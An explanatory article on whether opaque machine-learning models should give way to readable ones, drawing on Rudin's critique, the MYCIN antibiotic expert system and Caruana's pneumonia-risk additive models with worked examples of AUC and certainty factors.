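# Whether black-box machine learning should give way to white-box methods built on human knowledge

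## What black-box and white-box methods are

Machine learning is a way of producing computer programs from examples. A programmer chooses a general form of rule with adjustable numbers, and a fitting procedure sets those numbers so that the rule's answers match a collection of past cases. The finished rule, called a model, takes a new case, such as a patient's test results or a loan application, and returns an answer, often a probability. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, while others contain millions of adjusted numbers, and even their builders cannot say how a particular input led to a particular answer.

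A black box is a model whose computation people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. A white box is a model whose whole computation a suitably trained person can read and follow. Some white boxes come from machine learning. Others are programs built from hand-written knowledge, meaning rules, features or equations that people state themselves, and programmers have built these since at least the 1970s. As black boxes have spread into hospitals, banks and courts, researchers have disagreed about whether white boxes should replace them wherever a wrong answer can do serious harm.

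### Complexity, secrecy and who is asking

Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the two reasons for opacity have different consequences. If a model is complicated but public, outsiders at least know its inputs and its form, and they can run experiments on it. They may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple model that is kept secret. Secrecy can also lead to complexity, because a competitor could work out a very short secret formula from its answers, which gives a company that sells predictions a reason to make the formula long.

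COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds readable models, gives it as an example of a model that is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret. The program's documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the owner published it.

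Opacity also depends on the person. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of it that matter for explaining what it does. Those elements differ from person to person. In a bank's loan system, a teller needs to know what the input fields mean, while an engineer who has to repair the system needs to know what happens between input and output. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. It is "shallow" if a bank refuses someone a credit card and could find out why but does not tell them, "standard" if the bank's own analysts cannot find out, and "deep" if no expert could remove it even with the best efforts. A court order to disclose the reason would remove shallow opacity but do very little about the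 other two kinds.

A large model can still be transparent. Rudin describes loan models made up of many possible grounds for refusal, each a short combination of conditions, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of overdue accounts. The full list might have hundreds of entries, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies to them, because that one is enough for refusal.

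### Three kinds of program that people lump together

Discussions of "explainable AI" often don't distinguish between programs people write, models a computer learns in readable form, and black boxes that come with an explanation.

In the first kind, experts supply the knowledge. For example, a doctor states that a certain combination of findings points to a certain infection, and a programmer codes this as a rule.

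A learned white-box model is fitted to data, but its designers restrict it to a form that people can read, such as a short list of if-then rules. Another such form is the generalized additive model, whose score is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of inputs. The fitting procedure imposes the restriction. For example, CORELS, a program that Rudin and her collaborators developed, searches for the rule list with the lowest total of errors and penalties, where each rule adds a penalty. It therefore includes a rule only if the reduction in errors outweighs the penalty. On arrest records from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. Rudin remarks that the result looks like a rule of thumb that someone wrote without any data.

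A post hoc explanation leaves the black box unchanged and uses a second method to explain its output. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes several such methods. One of the best known, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the black box, fits a weighted sum to the answers, and reports the weights as the reasons for the original answer. The weighted sum is readable, but it is a different model from the one that produced the answer. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the black box does, and Rudin's case against post hoc explanation starts from the fact that fidelity is never perfect.

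Being built on human knowledge and being readable are therefore separate properties. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys and their own expertise, without a standard learning algorithm, yet defendants cannot read it. The Broward County rule list is readable, but the only human knowledge built into it is the choice of inputs. Garouani and colleagues study hybrids, in which designers write logical rules and use them to steer the training of a neural network. They present these hybrids as interpretable. People can read the rules, but the trained network still holds its own learned numbers, so reading the rules is not the same as reading the network. Evidence on whether to prefer human knowledge over learned patterns thus does not settle whether to prefer readable models over opaque ones, or the reverse.

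### Training, testing and AUC

To interpret claims about accuracy, readers need to know how researchers measure it. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 past patients, showing each patient's age, pulse and so on, and whether the patient died. Its analysts use 800 of the records for training, when the fitting procedure sets the model's numbers. They keep the other 200 as test data, because a program that merely memorised the training records would score perfectly on them but be unable to predict what would happen to a new patient.

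Five invented test patients are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Patient | Model's risk score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | died |
| B | 0.6 | survived |
| C | 0.4 | died |
| D | 0.3 | survived |
| E | 0.1 | survived |

If the hospital treats every score above 0.5 as a prediction of death, the predictions are correct for A, D and E but wrong for B and C, an accuracy of 60%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 corrects the prediction for C and raises accuracy to 80%, although the model has not changed. Researchers therefore often report AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case (here, a patient who died) above a random negative one. Two patients died and three survived, which makes six pairs. The model ranks A above all three survivors, and C above D and E but not B. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, about 0.83. Random ranking gives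 an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. Dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.83, even though the model would then give patient A, who died, a 9% risk. Testing on records from the same hospital also can't show how a model will perform under distribution shift, when the cases it is used on differ from those it was trained on. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and had no medical content. Such a shortcut can raise AUC on familiar data but fail at a hospital with other equipment.

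### Why a network is unreadable when every weight is visible

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes on the sum, usually after a small change such as replacing a negative sum with zero. A deep network has several such layers between input and output. The network's owner can print every weight, so nothing in it is literally hidden.

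Even in a toy network, the weight on an input may not reveal whether that input raises or lowers the output. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 1 or 0. One unit computes *x* + *y*. A second computes *x* + *y* − 1, replacing any negative result with zero. The output is the first unit minus twice the second. Switching *x* from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when *y* is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when *y* is 1. The weight on *x* is +1 in both units, but the effect of *x* depends on *y* and on how the next layer combines the two units.

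With two units, a reader can work through all four cases by hand. A network with 100 inputs, two layers of 1,000 units and one output has 1,101,000 weights, and is tiny by current standards. Zednik gives this kind of interaction as one reason why knowing the weights does not amount to understanding the network. His other reason is that many networks develop internal representations of abstract properties of their data that do not correspond to individual weights. The information that would explain an answer is then spread over many weights, each of which also contributes to other things. He notes that developers, who have full access to the weights, are often the first to ask for further explanation.

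### The dispute

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. She adds that in years of work on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit, she has not encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

Defenders of black boxes answer that we should use whichever model gets the best results. Medicine has long relied on treatments that worked in trials before anyone knew why. Outcome validation, judging a model by its measured results on new cases without following its computation, is therefore a respectable basis for trust. Choosing a less accurate model because it is readable can also harm the patients it misdiagnoses. A third view is that neither kind should be preferred in general, and that the choice should depend on the task and the people who must rely on the answer.

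Taken literally, the first two positions hardly conflict, because Rudin's rule applies where accuracy is equal and the defenders' argument applies where the black box is better. The two sides disagree mostly about the facts of how often a readable model can match an opaque one. They also judge differently how much accuracy is worth giving up when it cannot.

One chart has shaped many people's expectations about whether explainable methods are less accurate. It comes from a programme on explainable AI that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began in 2017. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. According to the call, the best-performing methods are often the hardest to explain, and the easiest to explain are less accurate. This is the accuracy-interpretability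 trade-off. The programme's manager charted this trade-off, and the chart appears in Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), and in Gunning and Aha's article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. It plots learning performance against explainability. Deep learning is high on performance and low on explainability, decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) are the opposite, and other families of method lie in between.

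Rudin objects that no data lie behind the chart. The axes have no units, and it is unclear which algorithms anyone would run to produce it. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would not be a fair test of readability. She also objects to the implied experiment, in which every method gets the same fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at a first model, find mistakes in the data, and try again, and a readable model helps them do so. She reports that on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements, though she gives no figure for them.

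The objection is right about the chart. In DARPA's own versions, Gunning labels the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha use the same word for the whole graph. But the lack of data behind the chart only leaves the claim unsupported and doesn't show it to be false. Rudin's positive case is strongest for tabular data, where each column has a meaning of its own, such as age or income. She says the usual methods perform about equally well on most such problems, and tuning one method can matter more than switching to another. She accepts that the choice of algorithm does affect performance for images and speech, where the raw inputs are pixels or sound.

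She hypothesizes that the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one, explains the pattern in tables. Because data are finite, many different models can fit them nearly equally well, and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains some that people can read. Even if she is right, finding a readable model can be a hard computational problem, and there may not be one for a task on which only a narrow range of models does well. In 2025, Garouani and colleagues still described two camps, one that sees an inverse relation between accuracy and explainability and one that considers it uncommon in practice.

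More general argument is unlikely to persuade many people in either camp. Tasks on which people have tried both kinds of method provide more useful evidence. Useful questions about each task include how large the accuracy gap is on cases the models have not seen, and what people gained by reading the white box, such as finding a mistake in the data they would otherwise have missed. Others are whether people would find out that the model was wrong by reading it or by waiting for outcomes, and how much harm could happen in the meantime.

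## MYCIN, a medical program written from experts' rules

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give. Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University began work on it in 1972, first for infections of the blood and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Specialists in infectious disease explained how they reasoned about such cases, and the programmers turned their explanations into rules without fitting them to data. MYCIN therefore relied almost purely on hand-written knowledge, and a trained person could read all of it. In his foreword to Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), which collects the project's results, the computer scientist Allen Newell calls MYCIN the "granddaddy" of expert systems, programs that give specialist advice from stored expert knowledge.

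Choosing an antibiotic is difficult because a very sick patient often can't wait for the laboratory to identify the organism. The patient may die if the drug doesn't work against it, but giving several drugs to be safe adds to the toxic effects. MYCIN therefore had to estimate which organisms were likely and then find a small set of drugs that would cover them.

### Rules and backward chaining

Rule 37, a typical example, applies to an organism whose identity is still uncertain. If the organism is Gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory dye), rod-shaped and aerobic (it grows in the presence of oxygen), there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8 out of 1, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe counts 200 such rules in the original program. According to an editor's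 note, there were almost 500 by 1978.

When an expert adds a rule, the program files it under whatever its conclusion is about and can use it from then on. Nobody has to decide where the rule belongs in a sequence, because the rules do not form a fixed flow chart.

MYCIN reaches a recommendation by backward chaining, which means it starts from the conclusion it needs and works back to the facts that would support it. Every consultation begins with a "goal rule", under which the program lists possible drugs and chooses the best if some organism needs treatment. The program must therefore establish whether any organism does. Under rule 90, an organism needs treatment if it is associated with significant disease, so the program looks for rules about significance. Under one of these, rule 38, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule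 draws conclusions about where the sample came from, so the program prompts the doctor for the site and applies the answer to rule 38, then to the rules that depend on it.

For laboratory results, the program instead asks the doctor first and uses its rules only if the doctor doesn't know. If it finds that one condition of a rule is false, it drops the rule without checking the remaining conditions. The questions can therefore be quite different from one patient to the next.

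### Certainty factors

Few medical rules hold without exception, so each rule has a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that an expert chose. Positive numbers mean evidence for the conclusion, and negative numbers mean evidence against it. Facts have certainty factors too, since a doctor may be unsure of an answer.

Suppose the doctor is certain that an organism is Gram-negative, gives 0.8 for its being a rod, and gives 0.6 for its being aerobic. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three, 0.6, as the certainty that all the conditions of rule 37 hold. It multiplies this by the rule's own strength of 0.8, so the rule contributes 0.48 towards Enterobacteriaceae. Now suppose a second rule contributes 0.5 towards the same conclusion. If *X* and *Y* are the two positive contributions, the combined certainty *Z* is

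*Z* = *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*)

which here gives 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The second rule closes half of the gap that the first one left between 0.48 and 1. The total can never exceed 1, and the order of the rules makes no difference, because the formula is the same as *X* + *Y* − *XY*.

Heckerman shows in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that this arithmetic follows from probability theory only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. His example is news reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. If a radio, a television and a newspaper report each count for 0.5 (a number chosen here for illustration), the formula gives 0.875 for the three together. It gives the same 0.875 if all three outlets copied a single source, although the reports would then be only one piece of evidence.

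Another of his examples concerns a burglar alarm that earthquakes can also set off. One sensible rule is that an earthquake suggests the alarm has sounded, and another is that an alarm suggests a burglary. But when a program chains these rules, news of an earthquake increases the suspicion of burglary. The news should reduce that suspicion, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. Someone could check each rule and still miss the mistake, which lies in how the rules combine.

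In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, MYCIN's builders concede that their theoretical justification for certainty factors was flawed and that the numbers mix the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it. A high number for *Streptococcus* partly reflects the danger of leaving it untreated, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% probability. In practice the flaws seem to have mattered less than one might expect. The builders found that small changes in the numbers did not disrupt the program, and that experts needed only four or five levels of strength. They also tried to put related pieces of evidence into a single rule to avoid counting them twice. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommend replacing certainty factors with belief networks, which are diagrams whose links show which facts depend on which. These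 networks follow probability theory, and people can still read them.

### Asking the program why and how

The doctor could answer any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, that the organism is a Gram-negative rod able to live with or without oxygen. It then prints a later version of rule 37, under which such an organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae if the patient did *not* catch it in hospital. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves one step up the chain of reasoning and replies that the category is needed to identify the organism.

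The HOW command works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how the program established the point about oxygen, it cites rule 27 and a certainty of 0.8. For the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

During a consultation, MYCIN records each goal, the rules it tried and whether each one succeeded. It produces these explanations by printing the relevant part of that record, so the programmers did not need a second model, whereas users of LIME do. There is little doubt that the explanations are faithful, because the doctor is reading the steps that led to the answer.

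### The blinded test

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the right treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a more careful test on meningitis. It is an edited version of their 1979 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. Several of them had helped build MYCIN, so it mattered that the judges were outsiders who did not know a computer was involved.

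A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. Yu and colleagues wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the start of treatment and ran MYCIN on it. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious disease, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. They had no time limit and could consult any textbook. The treatment the patient actually received counted as a tenth prescription for each case.

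Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then received the prescriptions in random order and a standard format. They rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
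|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only by two ratings out of 80. The statistical test in the article shows that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, not that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. With ten cases, it is reasonable to conclude that its advice was about as good as a specialist's. Even specialists got only moderate ratings, because the judges often disagreed. For example, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone for one patient with meningococcal meningitis. Four judges had made the same choice, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated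 MYCIN's prescription unacceptable.

MYCIN also recommended drugs sparingly. The doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

No one could have obtained these figures by reading the rules. The judges assessed MYCIN by its answers, as they would have assessed a black box, even though its rules were fully readable. The later identification of each organism provided a partial check on those answers, but this was not quite outcome validation, because no patient took a drug on MYCIN's advice. MYCIN's task was also easier than a bedside doctor's, because someone had already examined the patient and written down the findings.

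### Why it never reached the wards

Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that MYCIN was running only in a research setting and that routine use would require further evaluation. The builders intended to test it on hospital wards but never did. They retired its rules on infectious disease in 1978, the year before the *JAMA* article appeared. In *Major Lessons from This Work* they attribute the retirement to what they had learned about introducing such a program into clinics, and still describe MYCIN's decisions as excellent.

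MYCIN faced some practical obstacles. Doctors had to answer questions in the program's order and could not volunteer a fact that would have shown a line of questioning to be pointless. Someone also had to keep revising the rules to cover new drugs and newly discovered side effects. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program, whether it would benefit patients, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. Scott and colleagues expected both experts and non-experts to accept advice more readily from a program that could explain itself, but without a trial on the wards nobody could find out whether they were right about MYCIN.

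### Getting the rules out of the experts

The method also had a more general problem, which AI researchers call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Someone has to extract the rules from an expert a few at a time, try them on cases and correct them. MYCIN's builders found that medical knowledge was poorly codified and that experts often disagreed about it. Adding rules could also get harder as the collection grew, because some team members set each new rule's certainty factor by comparing it with existing rules on similar evidence, which meant rereading old rules each time. The work produced almost 500 rules, which covered a small part of medicine.

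Part of the difficulty is that experts can't state everything they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognize a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't say how. The economist David Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox. It affects some subjects more than others. Physicists can write down equations for how air moves, but chess masters could tell programmers only part of how they judge a position.

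William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, found that even the rules experts did state left out the reasons behind them. He built GUIDON, a program that used these rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) writes that it was "completely surprising" how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. They gave the steps from facts to conclusion, but no reason to believe that any step was right.

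One rule, for instance, bars the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule does not include this reason. A doctor who knows the reason can tell when to break the rule, such as when tetracycline is the only drug that could save a seven-year-old's life. MYCIN lacked the information to recognise such exceptions.

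Some rules could mislead a reader. One requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author included the age condition only to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but a reader could mistake age for a risk factor.

When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave reasons only slowly and tentatively. Some of the reasons doctors learn are wrong. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, though it remains a useful memory aid. An expert may thus trust a rule much as someone trusts a black box, because it has worked so far.

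The missing reasons matter most under distribution shift. *Major Lessons from This Work* points out that MYCIN's rules took the same form whether they stated a definition, a cause or a mere correlation. A reader therefore could not tell from a rule whether it would hold in every hospital, as a definition does, or was a correlation that might hold only where someone had noticed it. The treatment rules were easier to adapt to another hospital. For each organism, they listed the probability that a sample from Stanford Hospital would respond to each drug in the laboratory, such as 0.96 for gentamicin against *Pseudomonas*. These numbers came from laboratory records, and another hospital could easily replace them with its own.

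### Cyc, and where hand-written rules still work

One response is that MYCIN had too little knowledge, and that a program with broad knowledge of everyday life would fail less easily outside its specialty. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to build one. His team wrote common sense in formal logic, including facts so obvious that no textbook states them, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

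Four decades later Cyc contained tens of millions of statements, and Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold applications to businesses and government agencies. But people were still writing knowledge by hand, and Cyc's learning had not accelerated as hoped. Like MYCIN, Cyc could show the chain of statements behind a conclusion. However, nobody could read the whole collection, and most of it was private, so Cyc was largely a black box to outsiders even though its statements were readable.

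Hand-written rules can still suit smaller jobs, despite their failure to scale up. MYCIN's builders thought their method suited problems with a fixed list of possible answers, a limited vocabulary and a scope narrow enough for people to finish and refine the rules in a reasonable time. Tax software and programs that check eligibility for state benefits fit this description. The law itself defines the right answer in these cases, so experts can write down the actual rules, while a model trained on past tax returns would only learn to approximate them. Hospitals also use hand-written rules to check new prescriptions against a patient's allergies and other medicines. This is a much smaller task than MYCIN's, because the software doesn't have to make a diagnosis and the patient's details are usually already in the hospital's records.

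## Predicting death from pneumonia

MYCIN's rules came from doctors. By the mid-1990s, researchers were trying to learn from patient records, and one of these attempts led to the best-known argument for readable models. The Cost-Effective HealthCare programme funded a project across several institutions to test machine learning on medical problems such as pneumonia. Doctors who diagnose pneumonia must decide whether to admit the patient. Patients who are likely to die need a hospital bed, but those at low risk are cheaper to treat at home, and safer there because hospitals have their own dangers. The researchers wanted a model that could estimate a patient's risk of death before the doctor decided on admission, and they hoped to try it in a clinical trial.

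### The asthma rule

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a network reached an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. On a second dataset, which was used again in the 2015 paper, the network led by only about 0.02. Although the networks were more accurate, the team judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

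They made this decision because of a third method, a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana, who had worked on the original project, recalls that the program learned the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

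The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they said it probably reflected a true pattern in the records. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospital doctors regard them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. This care was apparently so effective that asthmatic patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

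Using a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit would be dangerous. The model would give asthmatic patients a low risk score, and the hospital might send them home without the care that had made their risk low.

The researchers inferred, but did not show, that the neural network contained the same pattern. They reasoned that a more accurate model trained on such data must have found what the rule learner found. They could have tested this by changing the asthma entry in some patients' records and checking whether the network's risk estimates fell. They also knew several ways to correct such a pattern, such as leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data or labelling them all as deaths. But these methods work only for a problem that someone already suspects. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually aggressive treatment, for example, and the network might then predict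 a lower risk for them. The team had no list of such patterns to check. Logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight, but the researchers could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

### A sum of curves

Logistic regression is easy to read but rigid. If it uses age as a single number, each extra year must add the same amount to the score, whether the patient is 30 or 80. The generalized additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted two decades later replaces each fixed weight with a curve. Its formula is

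log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

*p* is the probability that the patient dies, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death. *β*₀ is a baseline that is the same for every patient. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that converts one input, such as age, into a number of points, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the formula is logistic regression.

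The model includes pairs of inputs to capture effects that separate curves cannot express. In the pneumonia data, cancer adds the most risk for the youngest patients and less for older ones, while risk rises with age among patients without cancer. A reader can still inspect each pair as a heat map, a grid with one input along each side and colours showing the points for each combination of values.

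The fitting procedure builds the curves from very small decision trees. It starts with the same prediction for everyone and calculates the errors. It then fits a tree to those errors, using only one input to divide patients. A tree for age, for example, might add a little to the score of everyone over 67. The procedure adds a fraction of this tree to the age curve, moves on to the next input, and repeats the cycle many times. This technique, called gradient boosting, usually produces black boxes, because there may be a thousand trees and each can divide patients by several inputs at once. Here, each tree uses one input, so all the trees for age add up to a single curve, however many there are.

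After fitting the curves, the procedure ranks the possible pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error each could explain. The pneumonia data have 46 inputs and therefore 1,035 pairs. Caruana and colleagues kept ten, a number they chose by testing on held-back parts of the training data, so the finished model had 56 terms. They fitted it 100 times on random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The resampling also gave each curve error bars.

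*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern form of this method that Microsoft Research developed. The open-source package InterpretML includes it.

### One patient's score

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the baseline of −2.2, which is about right for a group in which 10% of patients die. The patient is 82 and has asthma. Terms not in the table contribute zero.

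| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 82 | +0.2 |
| Asthma | −0.3 |
| 36 breaths a minute | +0.5 |
| High blood urea nitrogen (a possible sign of kidney damage) | +0.4 |
| Temperature of 38°C | −0.1 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 |
| Total | −1.4 |

The probability of death is 1 / (1 + *e*^1.4), or about 19.8%. If the hospital admits only patients whose risk is above 20%, this patient is sent home because of the asthma term.

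A doctor who sees the table can correct the asthma term. Setting it to zero raises the total to −1.1 and the risk to 25%. Changing it so that asthma adds 0.3 points raises the total to −0.8 and the risk to 31%. The hospital admits the patient in both cases. Neither correction changes the rest of the model. Deleting a term also leaves the average score over the training patients unchanged, because the fitting procedure makes each term average zero over those patients.

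Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column before training doesn't solve the problem, because inputs that tend to accompany asthma can absorb some of its effect. The pattern would then remain in the model through those inputs. He recommends keeping such columns in the data, so that people can see the effect, and editing the term after training.

The right number for the edit cannot be learned from the records, because the asthmatic patients in them received prompt care. An expert has to estimate how they would fare without it, and may be wrong, as MYCIN's experts sometimes were. An edited model therefore combines curves learned from data with hand-written knowledge. The usual accuracy test cannot check the edit either. The test patients went to the same hospitals and got the same care, so an edit that protects asthmatic patients would probably make measured accuracy slightly worse.

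### What the other curves showed

The 2015 model reproduced the asthma pattern and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He and his colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients reach care sooner and doctors treat them more aggressively. The rule learner of the 1990s had not found these patterns. Caruana believes the neural network had, though again nobody tested it for this. If so, fixing only the asthma problem would have left other patients at risk.

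The heart-rate curve revealed a fault in the data. The model predicted high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates, but the same risk for every rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever prepared the records had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered zero, the same entry as for a missing measurement. In all, 91% of patients had a zero.

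Other features were harder to interpret. The age curve is flat up to about 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement, which changes people's activity and health insurance. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the sample. Risk also appears to fall after 100, which they attribute to having very few patients that old. A reader can see from the curve exactly how age affects the prediction, but not why.

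Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that their curves describe correlations, and that a curve can change if someone adds or removes another input and refits the model. Their more modest claim is that researchers can use a readable model to find questions about the data, which they can then investigate.

### Accuracy on two hospital tasks

Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom about 11% died. They trained on 9,847 and tested on the other 4,352, the same split as in the 1990s. They also tried a much larger task, predicting which hospital patients would return within 30 days of going home. For this they trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 from 2013, using 3,956 inputs that included laboratory results and summaries of doctors' notes.

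| Method | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, no pairs | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (averages many trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and trailed boosted trees by 0.0002 on readmission. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but one that beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, as in the 1990s, would have scored about 0.86, roughly level with the additive model. Caruana and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the order of the top methods may not mean much. But neither column gives any sign that a readable model had to be less accurate.

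Logistic regression was less accurate partly because it relied on human knowledge. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided age and the other measurements into ranges that made clinical sense, such as 64 to 68 and 69 to 72, and Caruana and colleagues used these ranges for logistic regression. When they gave the additive model the same ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its 0.014 lead over logistic regression. The curves the program learned were more accurate than the experts' ranges and just as readable.

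The readmission model is hard to read in full because it has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues don't expect anyone to study them all. They sort the terms by how much each contributes to a particular patient's score, and they say that often fewer than 100 matter. One patient in their examples has a 93% predicted chance of readmission. The six largest contributions all come from drugs, several of them for chemotherapy, which suggests a cancer that is not responding well to treatment. Together they add about 1.54 points to the score, which multiplies the odds of readmission more than fourfold. But going from the average risk of 9% to 93% takes almost 4.9 points, so these six terms account for only about a third of the difference. A doctor could follow the rest in principle, since the calculation is only addition, but would rarely have time.

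### Whether the model was wrong

A defender of black boxes can reply that the asthma pattern correctly predicted who was likely to die *given the care that hospitals normally provide*. Caruana agrees on this point, writing that an insurance company setting aside money for future claims should want a model that includes the asthma effect because it makes the forecasts more accurate. The danger came from using the same model to decide who could safely go without hospital care. Nobody could have determined that from the records, with a readable model or an opaque one, because the records did not include each patient's treatment. If they had, and if some asthmatic patients had gone without intensive care, even a simple model might have shown that those patients were at high risk.

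On this view, the hospital should define the decision a model is for, test the model on that decision, and use it for nothing else. Reading the model may even do harm if people mistake its correlations for causes and act on them.

This argument also reveals a weakness in editing. Treatment affected every patient's outcome, including the majority who did not have asthma. Suppose doctors gave extra care to patients with very low blood pressure, and this saved some of them. The model's curve would still show a higher risk at low pressures, as a doctor would expect, but the increase would be too small, and few people would notice. People reading the model catch patterns that look absurd, such as asthma appearing to lower risk, but they may miss an error with the same cause that only makes a sensible curve too flat. A hospital that has corrected the asthma term may then trust the rest of the model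 more than it should.

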